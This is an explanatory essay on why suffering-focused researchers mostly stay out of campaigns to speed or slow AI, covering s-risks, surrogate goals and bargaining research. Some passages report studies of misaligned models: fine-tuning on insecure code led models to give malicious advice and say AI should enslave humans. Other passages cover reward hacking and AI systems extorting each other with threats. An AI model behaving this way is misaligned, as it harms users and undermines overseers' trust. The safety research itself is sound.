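# Why suffering-focused researchers avoid pushing AI development faster or slower

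## Suffering-focused researchers and the question of AI's speed

Suffering-focused ethics is a family of moral views that prioritize preventing suffering, especially intense suffering, over creating happiness or other goods. Since 2013, a small group of researchers who hold such views, or at least take them seriously, have studied how advanced artificial intelligence could change the amount of suffering in the long-term future, and they tend to think the effect could be enormous. Many other people who expect effects that large from AI conclude that the world should slow or pause its development, and some conclude that the world should speed it up. The suffering-focused researchers have mostly campaigned for neither, and work instead on making the worst outcomes less likely whenever powerful AI arrives.

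### The moral views

If a nurse has one free hour, and one patient is in agony while twenty others are comfortable but would enjoy some company, almost everyone would send the nurse to the patient in agony. Suffering-focused views make the same judgement even when there are twenty million comfortable patients, or at least keep making it at higher numbers than other views do.

Suffering-focused views differ in how much priority they give to reducing suffering. Anthony DiGiovanni's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* (2023) describes some views on which an act that adds suffering is acceptable only if it also brings about a much greater amount of good. On stricter views, some forms of suffering are so bad that avoiding more of them always comes first. Simon Knutsson and Magnus Vinding add that the group of people who hold suffering-focused views has no sharp boundary. Some care only about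 consequences, while others care about compassion as a virtue, or balance a principle about suffering against one about respecting people's autonomy.

An s-risk (short for "suffering risk") is a risk of suffering so vast that it is significant even compared with all the future suffering we could expect to influence. Nothing that large has ever happened. The nearest familiar precedent is factory farming, which DiGiovanni uses as the historical comparison. Shoppers want cheap chicken and hardly any of them want the bird to suffer, yet the meat industry went from killing at least 10 billion land animals a year in 1970 to about 70 billion in 2020. S-risk researchers worry about similar indifference on the scale of many planets, or of vast numbers of digital minds, though philosophers dispute whether digital minds could suffer at all. An s-risk can also come from deliberate cruelty, or from natural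 processes that a civilisation could stop but doesn't.

A future can contain an s-risk and still look very good on average. Lukas Gloor's *Cause prioritization for downside-focused value systems* (2018) gives the example of an astronomically large population in which 99% of individuals are very well off and 1% suffer greatly. Many people would call that future wonderful, but it is still an s-risk because an astronomical number of individuals would suffer.

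The same essay also distinguishes downside-focused views, which in practice recommend mainly work to prevent bad futures, from upside-focused views, which recommend mainly work to secure very good ones. The choice is like that of a family that could sensibly spend its spare money on either fire insurance or a holiday cottage. Choosing the cottage doesn't mean the family thinks fires are fine, and an upside-focused view doesn't imply that bad futures are acceptable.

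The words "in practice" matter because Gloor sorts views by what they recommend given the facts. Someone who weighs happiness and suffering equally is upside-focused if wonderful futures are easier to bring about than terrible ones are to prevent, but could become downside-focused on learning otherwise. Gloor roughly estimates that a view is downside-focused if it treats reducing extreme suffering as perhaps 100 or 1,000 times more important than creating the best possible happiness. At lower ratios, the classification depends on further details. So a person can have suffering-focused sympathies and still be unsure whether their view is downside-focused.

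### The researchers

Most of the work comes from two organisations. The older is the Center on Long-Term Risk, a London charity that began in July 2013 and was at first run entirely by volunteers. It spent $28,422 in 2014, according to its *Transparency* page. It was called the Foundational Research Institute until March 2020, so older essays carry that name. As of late 2026, its *Team* page lists nine staff, six of them in research posts, and four research affiliates.

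Tobias Baumann and Magnus Vinding founded the younger organisation, the Center for Reducing Suffering, in 2020, according to the Effective Altruism Forum's wiki (Pablo and Leo, 2020). It is even smaller, with about three full-time posts by its own count in a fundraising post of late 2026. A year earlier, it was asking individual donors, its only source of money, for the $200,000 needed to fund a team of that size.

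Nearly all the suffering-focused writing that bears on AI's speed comes from five people. Brian Tomasik has written more than a hundred pieces on ethics and the far future for the website *Essays on Reducing Suffering*. Gloor and David Althaus wrote the definition of s-risk that DiGiovanni and others start from. At the Center on Long-Term Risk, DiGiovanni leads research on how AI systems might bargain without disaster. Baumann and Vinding have each written books on reducing suffering, and Baumann's is specifically about s-risks.

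These researchers know each other's work well. Tomasik advises both the Center for Reducing Suffering and the Center on Long-Term Risk, and Baumann co-founded the Center for Reducing Suffering and is a trustee of the Center on Long-Term Risk. The two organizations have about a dozen full-time posts between them, some in operations. When several of these researchers lean the same way, their agreement is weaker evidence than the same agreement among strangers would be.

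### What they have written about speed

In the wider debate, alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue the goals its designers intend. If a courier firm tells a routing program to cut delivery times and the program sends vans down pavements, the firm has a small alignment problem, because the program did what it was told but not what the firm intended. Alignment in this sense doesn't guarantee that the intended goals are good.

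A pause is a coordinated halt or limit on developing more capable AI, either for a fixed time or until certain conditions are met. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes a demanding version, a worldwide moratorium on the most advanced systems until the field has good reason to think it can go on without catastrophe, which might take decades. The usual motive, as Vinding put it in *Thoughts on AI pause* (2024), is that safety and governance work has fallen far behind AI's capabilities, and a pause would let it catch up.

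Here, a "speed campaign" means any effort whose main aim is to make AI development as a whole faster or slower. Advocating a pause is one example, and lobbying to remove rules so that AI arrives sooner is another. A safety rule that happens to delay one product does not count, because the delay is a side effect.

The main statements, in order of date:

- In 2013, in an essay revised up to 2015, Tomasik leaned towards slower technology. *Differential Intellectual Progress as a Positive-Sum Project* offers it as a general heuristic that advancing technology "may be net negative", with plenty of exceptions, because powerful tools could arrive before society has worked out how to use them well.
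- In 2018 Gloor wanted AI development to be careful and cooperative, without arms races that push people into rushed designs, and urged people with the right skills to give AI policy and strategy very high priority.
- Also in 2018, Baumann, in *An introduction to worst-case AI safety*, proposed a technical field devoted to preventing s-risks from AI, whether or not the AI does what its makers want. The proposal concerns how people design AI systems, and sets no target for when they should finish.
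- In 2023 DiGiovanni gave a tentative preference for targeted work, meaning work to block one specific route to a very bad outcome, over broad changes. Broad changes touch many features of the future at once and could backfire. They can also improve a wider range of futures, which DiGiovanni counts in their favour.
- In June 2024 Vinding doubted that pushing for a pause is among the best ways to reduce future suffering, and thought it "highly uncertain" whether any realistic pause would do good overall.
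- In 2026 the Center for Reducing Suffering, in *Should Suffering-Reducers Focus on AI?*, wrote that slowing or pausing AI is a popular idea that "raises difficult questions". It suggested research on neglected topics and building up a field of suffering-focused AI governance, while staying ready to act more directly if events call for it.

These writings are thin evidence for a doctrine. Only Vinding's essay is about a pause. The Center for Reducing Suffering gives the subject one sentence, at the end of a list of things that make AI hard to steer. Tomasik was writing about technology and economic growth in general, years before anyone was organising for an AI pause, and DiGiovanni's remark about broad changes was not specifically about campaigns to change AI's speed. The essays suggest that these researchers tend to stay out of the fight over speed, but no survey shows a consensus. Some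 people with suffering-focused values may well march for a pause without ever having written about it.

Newer policy writing fits this tendency but adds little argument for it. In *The Case for Suffering-Focused AI Governance* (2026), the Center for Reducing Suffering calls for better evaluation and monitoring of AI systems, restrictions on some uses, and international cooperation, but takes no position on the overall pace of development. In *The Moral Blind Spot in AI Governance*, Jon Leighton and David Veldran (2026) ask policymakers and developers to prioritize preventing suffering, assess how AI systems affect it, keep AI under responsible human control, and cooperate across borders. A government could do most of that at nearly any pace of development, though keeping AI under responsible control might require slowing down.

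How the organisations spend their time is probably better evidence than any single essay. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* covers experiments on how language models pick up malicious personas during training, a project to get AI systems to bargain in ways meant to leave no side worse off than it would otherwise have been, and work to predict which interventions would reduce s-risks and which could make them worse. In late 2026, the Center for Reducing Suffering was trying to raise $100,000 for one or two researchers in AI or space governance, and it planned a working group on s-risk and AI governance from January 2027. Neither organisation lists a campaign to speed up or slow down AI development among these activities, but that doesn't explain why. A charity with three staff might skip such a campaign because it thinks the idea is wrong, because it can't afford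 one, or because bigger groups already run them.

### Three separate claims

People who explain why they stay out of the fight tend to run together three claims that need different evidence and can come apart.

One claim is that the sign of changing AI's speed, meaning whether the overall effect is good or bad regardless of its size, is unclear. Nobody, on this view, can say with any confidence whether faster or slower AI would mean more suffering. The doubt has a long history in the field. *Open Research Questions*, an early and now outdated list from the Center on Long-Term Risk, gave its top priority, ten out of ten, to comparing the suffering that controlled and uncontrolled AI would cause. That comparison matters here because the standard case for delay is that it makes human control more likely. Someone who can't tell whether human control would reduce suffering can't use that argument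 to determine whether delay is good or bad. Better forecasts or arguments could overturn the claim, since it is about how the world works. Tomasik, who leans towards slower AI, already accepts it only in part.

A different claim is that campaigning to change the speed of AI development is a poor use of effort, which could be true even if slowing AI were certain to reduce suffering. Suppose a dozen people joining the campaign for a pause would raise its chance of success by one in a million. They might still do more good on a problem that almost nobody else is studying. Vinding argues that a pause could be desirable but hard to achieve, and that even if it were both desirable and achievable, other work might be better. The best use of an additional hour or dollar depends on who is spending it, so a former arms-control negotiator might reasonably reach a different answer from a philosopher.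 Vinding is still "by no means opposed" to advocating a pause and thinks a reasonable person could decide to do it.

If the expected benefit of changing AI's speed is close to zero, then campaigning over it is a waste of effort for anyone whose goal is to reduce suffering. But we can't infer from a campaign being a waste of effort whether faster AI would increase or reduce suffering.

The remaining claim is that a campaign to change AI's speed would be uncooperative, an objection that would apply even if the campaign took few resources and was sure to reduce suffering. Other people also care when AI arrives. Some hope it will bring cures in their own lifetimes, and others fear that haste will get everyone killed. Gloor argues for giving extra weight to actions that also serve other people's values, and less weight to actions that damage them, at least where many people or potential allies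 hold those values. A group that sped up or slowed down AI for its own ends could easily break that rule. The Center on Long-Term Risk also has a practical reason to stay on good terms with the AI safety community, the leading AI companies and government AI safety institutes, because in its *2025 Plans* it expected many promising technical measures against s-risks to be put into practice through them.

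This claim has the least direct support of the three in what the researchers have written about speed. Vinding's case against prioritising a pause does not use it. Gloor states the general rule without applying it to the pace of AI. The same essay includes "Buy more time to think" among the rules of thumb likely to be useful from both downside-focused and upside-focused perspectives. If that is right, cooperation is a much better objection to a campaign for faster AI than to a careful campaign for slower AI.

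## Why the worst outcomes matter more than the date

Suffering-focused researchers argue that a very bad long-term future could contain so much suffering that making it slightly less likely would do more good than almost anything else, including moving the arrival of advanced AI by a decade or two.

### Two futures and some arithmetic

Gloor illustrates the scale in *Cause prioritization for downside-focused value systems* with two imaginary futures. In "business as usual", humanity stays on Earth and life continues as it is today, including extreme poverty, disease and factory farming. In "astronomical suffering", a civilisation from Earth settles space. Vast numbers of beings exist, 90% of them in moderate suffering and 10% in strong or unbearable suffering, and there is hardly any happiness. Gloor gives each future a probability of 10% and assumes both last equally long.

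In a thought experiment, someone chooses between two projects. The first turns every business-as-usual future into a paradise where nobody suffers. The second shifts one percentage point of probability from astronomical suffering to business as usual.

Gloor doesn't quantify the suffering itself, but suppose business as usual contains 1 unit of suffering and the astronomical outcome contains 1,000,000. The paradise project then prevents 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 units in expectation, which is the average across possible futures, weighted by their likelihood. The other project prevents 0.01 × 999,999, or about 10,000 units, which is 100,000 times as much.

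The million is made up, but the conclusion holds for much smaller numbers. Making the terrible future one percentage point less likely prevents more suffering than paradise does if that future is more than 11 times as bad as business as usual, and a future with suffering on many planets would easily be that bad. The conclusion also doesn't depend much on the 10%. Gloor thinks futures this bad are very rare, because most futures with a lot of suffering would also have some happiness in them. But even if the probability were 1 in 10,000 and a project removed a tenth of it, the project would prevent 10 units, a hundred times what paradise prevents.

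The arithmetic doesn't show that anyone can lower the probability at all. The paradise project is just as hypothetical, so the comparison covers only how much good each would do if it succeeded. It still gives someone who wants to reduce suffering a reason to look for ways to prevent the worst futures before looking for ways to perfect ordinary ones.

### What a delay changes

Gloor also argues that delay by itself hardly changes the total. A nuclear war that almost wipes out humanity, for example, could set back the settlement of space. Unless such a setback lasts something like millions of years, Gloor thinks it matters negligibly compared with changing how a spacefaring future turns out. This reasoning comes from a 2003 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who pointed out that galaxies last for billions of years, while people can realistically affect delays of years or decades. Bostrom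 was counting lost value, and calculated that lowering existential risk (the risk that humanity dies out or permanently ruins its prospects) by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

The same calculation applies to suffering and AI. Suppose the terrible future would last a billion years, and a pause delays its start by ten years without changing anything else, including when it ends. That future then contains one hundred-millionth less suffering. With the figures above, the expected reduction is 0.001 units, a ten-millionth of what lowering the probability of that future by one percentage point would achieve.

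For someone who adds up suffering over the whole future, the date when AI arrives matters almost entirely through its effect on how things turn out. A pause could prevent a great deal of suffering if it gives developers time to remove a dangerous flaw, but it would prevent almost none if it only delays the same flawed system.

Gloor's point refutes only the idea that postponing astronomical suffering is worthwhile in itself. If a ten-year delay changed the chance of the terrible future by one in a billion, in either direction, that change would already matter as much as the delay itself. By the same arithmetic, a campaigner who could show that slower AI makes the worst futures even slightly less likely would have a strong case for slowing down.

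The argument is also not very persuasive to people who care mainly about those alive now, because ten years is a long time to someone with a disease that AI might help to cure. Gloor accepts that there are many arguments for work that reliably helps in the short run, but sets them aside because most of the expected value seems to lie further in the future.

### How likely the worst cases are, and how many causes they have

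A well-known problem with multiplying small probabilities by enormous stakes is that anyone can invent a future a trillion times worse than the terrible one, give it a tiny probability, and insist that preventing it take priority over everything else. To avoid this, the argument must rely on worst cases that are more than barely possible.

DiGiovanni accepts the condition and grants that the worst s-risks seem much less likely than human extinction. Nobody has direct evidence of anything on that scale, and most intelligent agents have goals other than increasing suffering. But agents can cause suffering without wanting it, as factory farming shows, and better technology and space settlement could give people or AI systems far more power to cause it.

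Gloor adds that there are many possible routes to such a future, and people tend to underestimate the chance that at least one of many unlikely things will happen. With twenty independent routes, each with a probability of 0.5%, the chance that at least one occurs is about 9.5%. Gloor also tentatively suggests that s-risks might follow a power law, with a few extreme events accounting for most of the total harm. Wars and famines may follow this pattern. If so, a few decades without a world war are not very reassuring, because the most harmful events are very rare.

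These are decent reasons not to dismiss s-risks, but they don't amount to an estimate, and the 0.5% in the example is invented, as the million was. In *Avoiding the Worst*, Baumann focuses on risks that are "both realistic and avoidable". That is the right restriction, though people will disagree about which risks meet it.

The choice of what to work on depends more on a different assumption, that a large share of expected future suffering will come from a relatively small set of factors that people today can influence. DiGiovanni's case for concentrating on worst outcomes requires this assumption. DiGiovanni compares it with mental health, where a reformer could target a single root cause if most mental illness had one, but would have to choose among hundreds of separate treatments if it had hundreds of causes.

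This is in tension with the point about many routes. Having more routes makes it more likely that something goes badly wrong, but it also reduces how much anyone achieves by blocking one of them. In the example with twenty routes, closing one completely lowers the overall risk by less than half a percentage point. That would still be a far bigger gain than the paradise project offers, but its small size weakens the case for specialising in a single route.

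In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Model Persona Research Agenda*, Niels Warncke writes that no specific path to catastrophe stands out as particularly likely, which makes it hard to work backwards from the goal of preventing one. He therefore proposes studying traits that would be dangerous on many paths, such as spite, sadism and a taste for punishment. A misaligned AI that is indifferent to people would be bad, but a sadistic one could do worse than destroy everything of value. There may well be many paths to catastrophe but only a few traits that make them so dangerous. Studying those traits is a sensible bet, though the evidence that future suffering is concentrated in this way is still mostly conceptual.

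### What targeted work consists of

DiGiovanni distinguishes between targeted and broad work, though many cases fall in between. Targeted work starts from a clear model of how one very bad outcome would happen. Broad work includes promoting moral norms against risking large-scale suffering, making political institutions more stable, and gathering knowledge for people who will be in a better position to act later.

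Targeted work is less likely to backfire because it touches only a few factors, which researchers have some hope of understanding. But it depends on their model being right. A researcher who leaves out one crucial factor can choose a measure that does nothing, and may be very confident in it. Broad work relies less on any single story about the future. DiGiovanni thinks it is unclear which approach is better once people take their uncertainty seriously.

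A campaign to speed up or slow down AI development is about as broad as an intervention can be. It could change which companies and countries lead, what methods they use, how much safety research exists when powerful systems arrive, and what the politics are like at that point. Broad and targeted work can overlap, though. DiGiovanni counts coordination between AI laboratories as targeted, because developers in a race have an incentive to skimp on precautions against unlikely disasters, but laboratories that stopped racing would probably also slow down.

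The earliest proposals were for fail-safe measures, which address what should happen if alignment fails. Gloor (2016), in *Suffering-focused AI safety*, argued that the amount of suffering could differ enormously even among futures where an uncontrolled AI destroys humanity. A fail-safe works like the brake on a lift, which grips the rails when the cable snaps and leaves the passengers stuck between floors but alive. To build one into an AI, researchers would identify the futures they least want, work out which features of a system lead there, and remove or limit those features to make such futures less likely even if the system fails at its main purpose.

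By 2018 Gloor was recommending designs that stay open to human correction, because they give people longer to notice a flaw. Gloor also suggested starting with an AI that has little impact on the world beyond making it more stable, and postponing any attempt to specify human values in full. Until designers make that attempt, they avoid the risk of giving an AI almost the right values, which could turn out worse than giving it random goals.

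Baumann collected further ideas in *Focus areas of worst-case AI safety*. In a later comment under *An introduction to worst-case AI safety*, Gloor described most of the 2016 proposals as inapplicable and much too "clumsy" compared with the most promising approaches to alignment, and disliked many of Baumann's for similar reasons. Gloor tentatively preferred research on threats and bargaining, and on ways to use AI for some decisive protective task before anyone has fully specified human values. Gloor had proposed the first batch of measures, so withdrawing most of them is evidence against the hope that the worst outcomes would be fairly easy to avoid. It may also explain why the field now puts so much of its effort into bargaining.

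A surrogate goal is a harmless decoy target for threats. Caspar Oesterheld came up with the idea in unpublished work in 2016, and Baumann named it in a blog post a year later, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*.

Suppose Bob lets an AI agent run his business, and a competitor, Alice, tells the agent that she will spend $100 on advertisements attacking Bob unless he leaves the local market. If the agent refuses and Alice carries out the threat, Bob's business suffers and Alice loses $100. Now suppose Bob had already given the agent an additional goal, which was to treat Alice burning $100 of her own money as exactly as bad as her spending it on the advertisements. Alice could then threaten to burn the money instead, with the same chance of getting her way. If the agent refused and she carried out that threat, she would still lose $100,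 but Bob's business would be unharmed.

S-risk researchers worry that one AI might threaten to create huge numbers of suffering minds to extort another AI that cares about preventing suffering. With a working decoy, carrying out the threat would use up some of the threatener's resources but hurt nobody.

The decoy works only if Alice believes that the agent really has the goal and the agent responds to the decoy threat as it would to the real one. If it gave in less often when she threatened to burn money, she would go back to the advertisements. Even if the agent treats both threats the same, Alice has no particular reason to choose the harmless one, so Bob might make the agent slightly less willing to give in to the original threat.

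In *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) tried to give language-model agents this kind of goal. They wrote 101 scenarios, each with an ordinary threat and an equally expensive threat to burn money. They checked whether a model with the decoy goal gave in to the money-burning threat as often as the unmodified model gave in to the ordinary one. Each scenario also had a pointless variant, such as a threat to spend $100 on baking pineapple pizzas, to check that the agents hadn't started giving in to everything.

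The team tried plain instructions, additional training, and a procedure with three separate prompts, which they tested with and without extra training for one step. In the three-prompt procedure, the model first decides whether a scenario contains a decoy threat. It then rewrites that threat as an ordinary one under a new prompt, and responds to the rewritten version under a third prompt that doesn't mention decoys. The separation matters because the model may be more inclined to refuse if its prompt shows that nobody will get hurt, which would defeat the purpose.

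Additional training reproduced the ordinary responses best, the three-prompt procedure did almost as well, and plain instructions did much worse. The three-prompt procedure had the fewest side effects. In 1,216 situations where an agent could stop money from burning but nobody had made a threat, the procedure shifted the models' choices by at most about 1–5%, depending on the model, compared with about 9% for the models given additional training.

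This is an early step from theory to practice. The models included GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, which are old by 2026 standards, and GPT-3.5 refused to rewrite threats so often that the team had usable answers for only 55 of the 101 scenarios. The agents could only give in or refuse, whereas a real target could call the police or make a counteroffer. More importantly, the experiment tested only the target's side of the exchange. It didn't test whether a threatener would trust the decoy and switch to it, which may well be the harder part.

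Surrogate goals are one type of safe Pareto improvement, a change to the way agents bargain that leaves every party better off, whatever strategies they started with. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's April 2026 plan, *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, DiGiovanni gives an example of the problem such changes might solve. Two AI systems want the same resource, and each irrevocably instructs a successor to demand 60% of it before finding out that the other has done the same. Because the demands add up to 120% and neither successor can back down, they may end up fighting.

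One possible remedy is a simulated war. Both sides make the demands they would have made anyway, but if the talks fail, they run a simulation of the conflict and honour its result. They only have to agree that losing a simulated war is better than losing a real one. They don't need to agree on a fair split, and neither has to give up any bargaining power.

If conflict becomes less damaging, however, agents may bargain harder, just as a well-insured driver might take corners faster. Each side will therefore join an arrangement that limits the damage only if the other's demands don't rise as a result. Researchers haven't settled how to define that condition or exactly when a party needs it. The two sides could also favour different arrangements and end up bargaining over which to use.

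Well-meant safety rules can also prevent an AI from adopting a surrogate goal. DiGiovanni imagines developers who forbid an AI to change its values without human approval. If a war between AI systems killed everyone who could give approval, the surviving system could never adopt such a goal.

DiGiovanni expects advanced AI systems to use safe Pareto improvements by default, and sees the research as a way to make that more likely. The benefit of the research is therefore smaller than the size of the averted disaster would suggest. Surrogate goals also arguably work only if an AI adopts them before it makes any other bargaining commitments, which gives a very small field a deadline. The field could use more time, which is a reason to prefer slower AI if other things stay equal.

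### Whether somebody else would do it anyway

In *An introduction to worst-case AI safety*, Baumann argues that this kind of work is important, tractable and neglected. These three criteria are a standard checklist in effective altruism, the movement that tries to work out how to do the most good.

The importance of worst-case AI safety depends partly on whether AI will transform the long-term future and partly on values. People with downside-focused views tend to favour it, while those with upside-focused views tend to favour alignment. Baumann argues that worst-case safety may be more tractable because preventing particular bad outcomes is less ambitious than getting an AI to pursue human values, which may be complicated and easy to get wrong. But Baumann recognises that the hard part might be getting any reliable guarantee about an advanced AI's behaviour, in which case preventing particular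 outcomes would hardly be easier.

The main argument for focusing on the worst outcomes is that work to prevent them is neglected. Baumann thinks it's a mistake to count only the people working on a problem today, because others may soon join them. A company has an obvious reason to pay for alignment, since customers want a powerful system to do what they ask. It has much less reason to pay for precautions against an unlikely catastrophe whose victims may be digital minds in the distant future. So Baumann expects money and talent to go into alignment as AI improves, and worst-case safety to stay neglected.

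Baumann said it would be a striking coincidence if alignment work were also the most effective way to reduce s-risks. A reader objected in the comments that the same tools might serve both purposes, because computer science is full of such coincidences. For example, a search engine uses the same algorithms for very different queries, and a method for sorting numbers will also sort words.

In reply, Gloor conceded that if most of the danger came from AI systems that nobody had managed to align, people worried about s-risks should simply work on the top priorities in alignment. But Gloor doubted this was the case, because the very worst failures may come from alignment that partly succeeds. Baumann wasn't convinced, since a completely misaligned AI could also cause suffering as a side effect or fight with other systems. Baumann instead answered that people could in principle align an AI with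 the goal of preventing s-risks, but in practice will align it with human values or some commercial aim. That is a good answer, although Baumann noted that it arguably turns a technical problem into one of choosing goals.

Recent research supports the reader's objection more strongly than the evidence available in 2018 did. Jan Betley and colleagues, including Warncke and Daniel Tan of the Center on Long-Term Risk, trained language models to write insecure code without telling the user. Some of the models then gave malicious advice on unrelated subjects and said that AI should enslave humans. The study was published in *Nature* in 2026, and according to the center's *Research* page, some models gave misaligned answers in as many as half of cases.

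The Center on Long-Term Risk studies this effect, known as emergent misalignment, because a malicious AI would be especially dangerous from an s-risk perspective. A chatbot that talks about enslaving its customers would also be a commercial disaster, and the center reported at the end of 2025 that OpenAI and Anthropic had both done follow-up work. Its researchers also led work on a remedy called inoculation prompting. During training, they add an instruction that openly asks for the unwanted behaviour, and they leave it out when people use the model. The model learns less of the behaviour as a general habit, apparently because the instruction already accounts for it. Anthropic found the technique effective against reward hacking, where a model exploits flaws in its scoring instead of doing the task, and against the wider misalignment that can follow.

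Warncke, Riché and Tan (2025) write in *A Case for Model Persona Research* that preventing malicious personas probably reduces both existential risk and s-risk. If they are right, then by Baumann's rule about counting future effort, this part of worst-case safety is less neglected than its small number of dedicated researchers suggests. The work might still have been a very good use of those researchers' time, since a handful of people helped start a line of research that much larger companies continued.

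Bargaining research fits Baumann's prediction better. In 2025, the Center on Long-Term Risk was still drafting proposals to AI companies on safe Pareto improvements. The 2026 agenda describes a future pitch to the companies' technical staff, deliberately limited to measures that require little effort. In *Evals for “SPI-incompatible” behavior and reasoning*, DiGiovanni (2026) explains how to test whether current models make or recommend commitments that would rule out safe Pareto improvements later, and invites collaborators to take the next steps.

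Few people are available to work on these problems. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Summer Update 2026* (2026) attributes slow progress on bargaining to "very limited capacity". Of the eight research fellows who started that June, six worked on personas, one on safe Pareto improvements and one on overall s-risk strategy. The organisation ran a four-week online course in August, partly to find potential hires, and it hopes to hand some of the conceptual questions to AI research assistants. So far, DiGiovanni and colleagues have found the models they tried mostly poor at reasoning about safe Pareto improvements, even when given a lot of background material.

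## How faster or slower AI could change future suffering

If the timing of advanced AI matters mainly because it affects how things turn out, then judging whether faster or slower is better means examining each of those effects. A delay would give people more years to prepare. It could also change who builds the first very powerful systems, how well rival countries get along by then, and whether anyone ever settles space. Some of these changes would probably reduce suffering and others would probably increase it, but the direction is unclear for those with the highest stakes.

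### What slower development might improve

Tomasik's *Differential Intellectual Progress as a Positive-Sum Project*, on the Center on Long-Term Risk's website, is still the fullest suffering-focused argument for slower technology. Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon had already proposed reducing the risks of AI through "differential intellectual progress", in which work on safety and philosophy outpaces work on AI's capabilities. Tomasik adopts the idea but would replace the word "risk" with "suffering".

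The main benefit of slower progress, on this account, is time to think. People who have longer to consider what they want from AI, and to compromise with others who want something different, will probably make fewer terrible choices. Tomasik compares this to crystals, which have fewer defects when they grow slowly. He also argues that if people in the Middle Ages had rushed to build general AI, they would have built it with medieval politics and social norms. Their ideas would have improved quickly along the way, but not as much as ours did over several extra centuries.

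The crystal analogy is a reply to the objection that rich societies tend to be more reflective, so the world should get rich as fast as possible. If AI arrives when the world economy reaches a certain size, the economy will be that size whether it grew quickly or slowly, so what matters is how much wisdom society gains per unit of growth. Tomasik suspects it gains more when growth is slow, but he considers the overall effect of economic growth unclear.

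Both analogies are only suggestive. The medieval one involves centuries, and no campaign could plausibly delay AI that long. It also assumes that values improve over time. Tomasik thinks this has been true for almost all of history, but Gloor points out that it hasn't been true for farm animals.

On the other hand, a short delay might be worth more now than when Tomasik wrote *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering*, an essay begun in 2014. In it, he guessed that human-level AI was about 90 years away, so a five-year delay would have added about 6% to the time available for preparation. If powerful AI is five years away, the same delay would double that time.

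More reflection could also help the wrong side. Tomasik gives the example of shelters that would let civilisation recover from a near-extinction. Ten people work for the shelters and one works against them, believing that they make space settlement more likely without making it more humane. If better education multiplies both groups by 100, their proportions stay the same, but the opponent is worse off because the net effort in favour of shelters rises from 9 to 900. Tomasik hopes there aren't many cases like this.

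Slower development might also go with weaker races between developers, though each probably affects the other. A team in a race needs to build something that can win, even if it is much worse than the team's ideal and ignores what the other teams want. With less pressure, the teams have time to negotiate over how AI should turn out. This is one of the better arguments for slowing down, but it only works if the delay eases the competition, since five more years of an equally intense race would do much less good.

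Slower AI development would also allow more time for precautions against suffering in digital minds. Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, think some future digital minds might be sentient. Tomasik worries in particular about simulations detailed enough to contain beings that feel, and about "suffering subroutines", component programs inside a larger AI that might experience something like distress. A developer in a hurry is unlikely to guard against either. Tomasik also imagines violent video games whose makers advertise that the enemies are conscious, and would rather such technology didn't arrive until society is more humane. Beckers makes the most extreme version of this argument in *AAAI*, concluding that humanity shouldn't try to create an AI at all because even a very small chance of causing it extreme suffering is unacceptable.

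Steve Grand, who was trying to build simple artificial creatures with imaginations, defended the work by arguing that it would make people ask hard questions about consciousness. Tomasik is sceptical because this kind of argument can justify either slowing a technology down, to leave more time for reflection, or speeding it up, so that people start reflecting while the technology is still weak. He also thinks philosophers already have enough technical work to discuss.

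Tomasik thought slower progress towards human-level AI was likely to be "on balance beneficial". But in the same essay he advised against lobbying to slow AI developers down, at least in the short term, because suffering reducers need them as allies.

### How slowing down could backfire

These benefits depend on nearly everyone slowing down. If only the careful developers do, the careless ones take the lead, and the world may get AI almost as soon, but from people who have thought less about it.

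Tomasik considers a slowdown in the United States but not in China. When he wrote, China seemed to care less about animal welfare and had a more authoritarian government, so it could be slightly worse for China to control the future. But he guesses that this matters very little compared with the worldwide pace of AI development. Most civilian technology crosses borders, and American military research tends to set the pace for other countries, so slowing it might slow them too. China could also catch up with American levels of humane concern in a few decades.

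That last point is reassuring if AI is 90 years away, but much less so if the decisive systems arrive within ten years, because the values of whoever is ahead then might last for a very long time. The objection also applies to companies within a single country, which could differ just as much in how careful they are.

Another reason not to wait is that conditions may get worse. Tomasik grants that they are fairly good now by historical standards, and that a long delay could allow time for something like a new cold war between the United States and China. Growth may also help people cooperate, because everyone can gain, whereas in a stagnant economy one group's gain is more often another's loss. Trying to slow the economy might even bring AI sooner, if stagnation made great powers hostile to each other and governments spent heavily on military technology as trade shrank.

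The value of delaying AI depends on whether the next decade will be more cooperative than this one, and the history of technology isn't enough to predict that. Someone who expects international institutions to improve should want AI to arrive after they do, while someone who expects a war has a reason to want it sooner.

Slowing AI software while chips keep improving may leave developers with much more computing power than they know how to use. The first team to work out how to use it could then advance very suddenly, leaving little time to notice mistakes. Cheaper computing would also let more groups, including extreme ones, compete to build AI. For these reasons, Tomasik lists faster hardware among the technologies that are probably bad to accelerate. Slowing chips as well as software would mostly avoid the problem.

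Finally, a delay prolongs whatever suffering AI would have ended. If advanced AI would abolish factory farming, perhaps by making meat grown from cells cheaper than meat from animals, a ten-year delay would mean another 700 billion land animals killed for meat, at the 2020 rate. That is an enormous amount of suffering by any ordinary standard, though small next to a future with suffering on many planets. But AI might just make factory farms more efficient instead of replacing them.

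### Who is in control, and whether anyone settles space

A delay could change how many groups have powerful AI at the decisive time, but it isn't clear which number is best. One possibility is a "singleton", a world order with a single decision-maker at the top. Sotala and Gloor (2017), in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, note that a singleton could prevent almost any outcome it wanted to, including vast suffering. It would also avoid wars between AI systems, but if it had bad values, nobody could stop it.

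Tomasik thinks faster work by the leading project might make a singleton more likely but human control of it less likely. Slower work might give rivals time to catch up, which could lead to compromise or conflict. Gloor adds that a world of many competing AI systems may contain especially large numbers of sentient subroutines, because each system must keep modelling and reacting to its rivals under time pressure. None of this gives a clear reason to prefer that advanced AI arrive earlier or later.

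Whether anyone settles space matters even more, because human civilisation couldn't create suffering on an astronomical scale without expanding beyond Earth. Human extinction caused by AI wouldn't prevent settlement, since almost any goal gives an advanced AI some reason to expand, if only to build more computers and learn more. Even an AI whose only goal was to press its own reward button might spread out to protect itself from aliens. Tomasik therefore expects nearly all sufficiently advanced AI systems to settle space, though an AI with modest goals and a bias towards simple plans might not.

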